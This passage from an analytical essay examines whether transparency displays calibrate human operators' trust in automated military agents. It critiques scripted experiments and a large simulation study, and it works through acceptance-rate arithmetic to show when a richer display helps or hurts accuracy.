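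Most of the agents are also scripted. Wischnewski and colleagues found that many papers described their systems only as automated, while five used machine learning and eight referred to artificial intelligence. A script lets researchers set the reliability exactly, which the design requires. But it also lets them decide what mistakes the agent makes and whether the display can expose them, as the difference between Short's two experiments shows. A learned agent may fail in ways its designers did not think to put on the display.

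In service, often nobody knows how reliable the agent is. Suppose a new supply vehicle completes its first 20 runs without a failure. If its true success rate were 86 per cent, it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing so. An operator whose trust is 87 on a scale of 0 to 100 might be almost exactly right or 13 points too low. The 20 runs also provide little evidence of how the vehicle will perform on unfamiliar roads, in new weather, or against an enemy who has started to interfere with its camera. Researchers can measure how operators' trust changes in such conditions, but they cannot measure how well calibrated it is until they have enough outcomes to compare it with.

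### Simulated operators

A computer simulation can test any combination of display and reliability, and can generate as many cases of wrong advice as a study needs. In *When to Trust the Machine*, Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026) simulated 24,000 people, each making 1,000 decisions with an automated driving assistant. The assistant was right 60, 70 or 90 per cent of the time. It gave no explanation, only its confidence, only a brief rationale, or its confidence, rationale and uncertainty together.

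Hani and colleagues measured calibration error as the gap between a simulated person's trust, scored from 0 to 1, and the assistant's reliability. The average error was 0.45 with no transparency and 0.26 with the most. They conclude that transparency accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in calibration and describe this as evidence to guide the design of AI systems.

The result depends on how they programmed the operators. On average, simulated people had a learning rate of 0.10 after good outcomes and 0.30 after bad ones. In a model like the earlier one of the pessimistic supervisor, trust *T* in an assistant with reliability *r* would settle where the expected gains and losses balance:

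0.10*r*(1 − *T*) = 0.30(1 − *r*)*T*.

This gives trust of 0.33, 0.44 and 0.75 for the three levels of reliability. Someone whose trust started at 0.5 would get close to these values within about 30 decisions.

Without transparency, however, the simulated people's trust stayed between 0.43 and 0.52, near where it began, for all 1,000 decisions. With full transparency, it reached 0.58, 0.69 and 0.86 on average, almost the same as the assistant's reliability. The program must have let transparency change how people learned, because those without it learned almost nothing from a thousand outcomes. An experiment would need to find out whether real people learn this way.

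The existing evidence suggests that experiments do not show that transparency calibrates trust. Wischnewski and colleagues report that people can generally tell reliable systems from unreliable ones without help, but often adjust their trust too little or too slowly.

Averaging over 24 million simulated decisions gives very precise results, but it doesn't test the simulation's assumptions. If a programmer assumed that explanations distract people from outcomes, another 24 million decisions would produce an equally precise result that transparency does harm. Hani and colleagues acknowledge that their results need checking with human participants. Until then, a simulation like theirs is more useful for planning experiments. Researchers can vary its assumptions, see which ones change the result most, and measure those in people first.

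### Whether better decisions are enough

Defenders of transparency can reply that an armed force needs operators to accept good advice and reject bad advice, and that a display that helps them do so is worth having whether or not anyone measures their trust. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, transparency improved accuracy of use, while feedback designed to correct people's trust added nothing. On this view, calibrated trust is one possible explanation for good decisions, and a buyer doesn't need to know whether it is the right one.

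This is a good reply when the test resembles the job, including how often the agent is wrong and how serious each kind of error is. It is weaker when the agent's reliability may change, because a display can improve accuracy just by making people accept more advice. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) note that transparency typically makes people use automation more accurately but can also increase their bias towards agreeing with it.

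In the earlier invented example, a richer display raised an operator's acceptance of right advice from 80 to 91 per cent and of wrong advice from 40 to 60 per cent. Her accuracy rose by five points because the agent was right 80 per cent of the time. If the agent moves to unfamiliar terrain where it is right only 60 per cent of the time, and she keeps accepting advice at the same rates, she makes about one more wrong decision per hundred with the richer display than with the plain one. The two displays lead to equal accuracy when the agent is right about 64 per cent of the time.

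An operator with well-calibrated trust would notice if the agent became less reliable and would then accept less of its advice. Calibration therefore matters most when reliability changes after the test, but a test at a single level of reliability cannot show whether the operator would adjust.

In Tatasciore's 2024 experiment, people using a high-transparency display accepted more of the right advice but no more of the wrong advice. If those acceptance rates stayed the same with a more or less reliable agent, the display would still improve accuracy. A buyer can test a display for this effect without a trust questionnaire by counting the wrong recommendations that operators accept, then repeating the test with a less reliable version of the agent.
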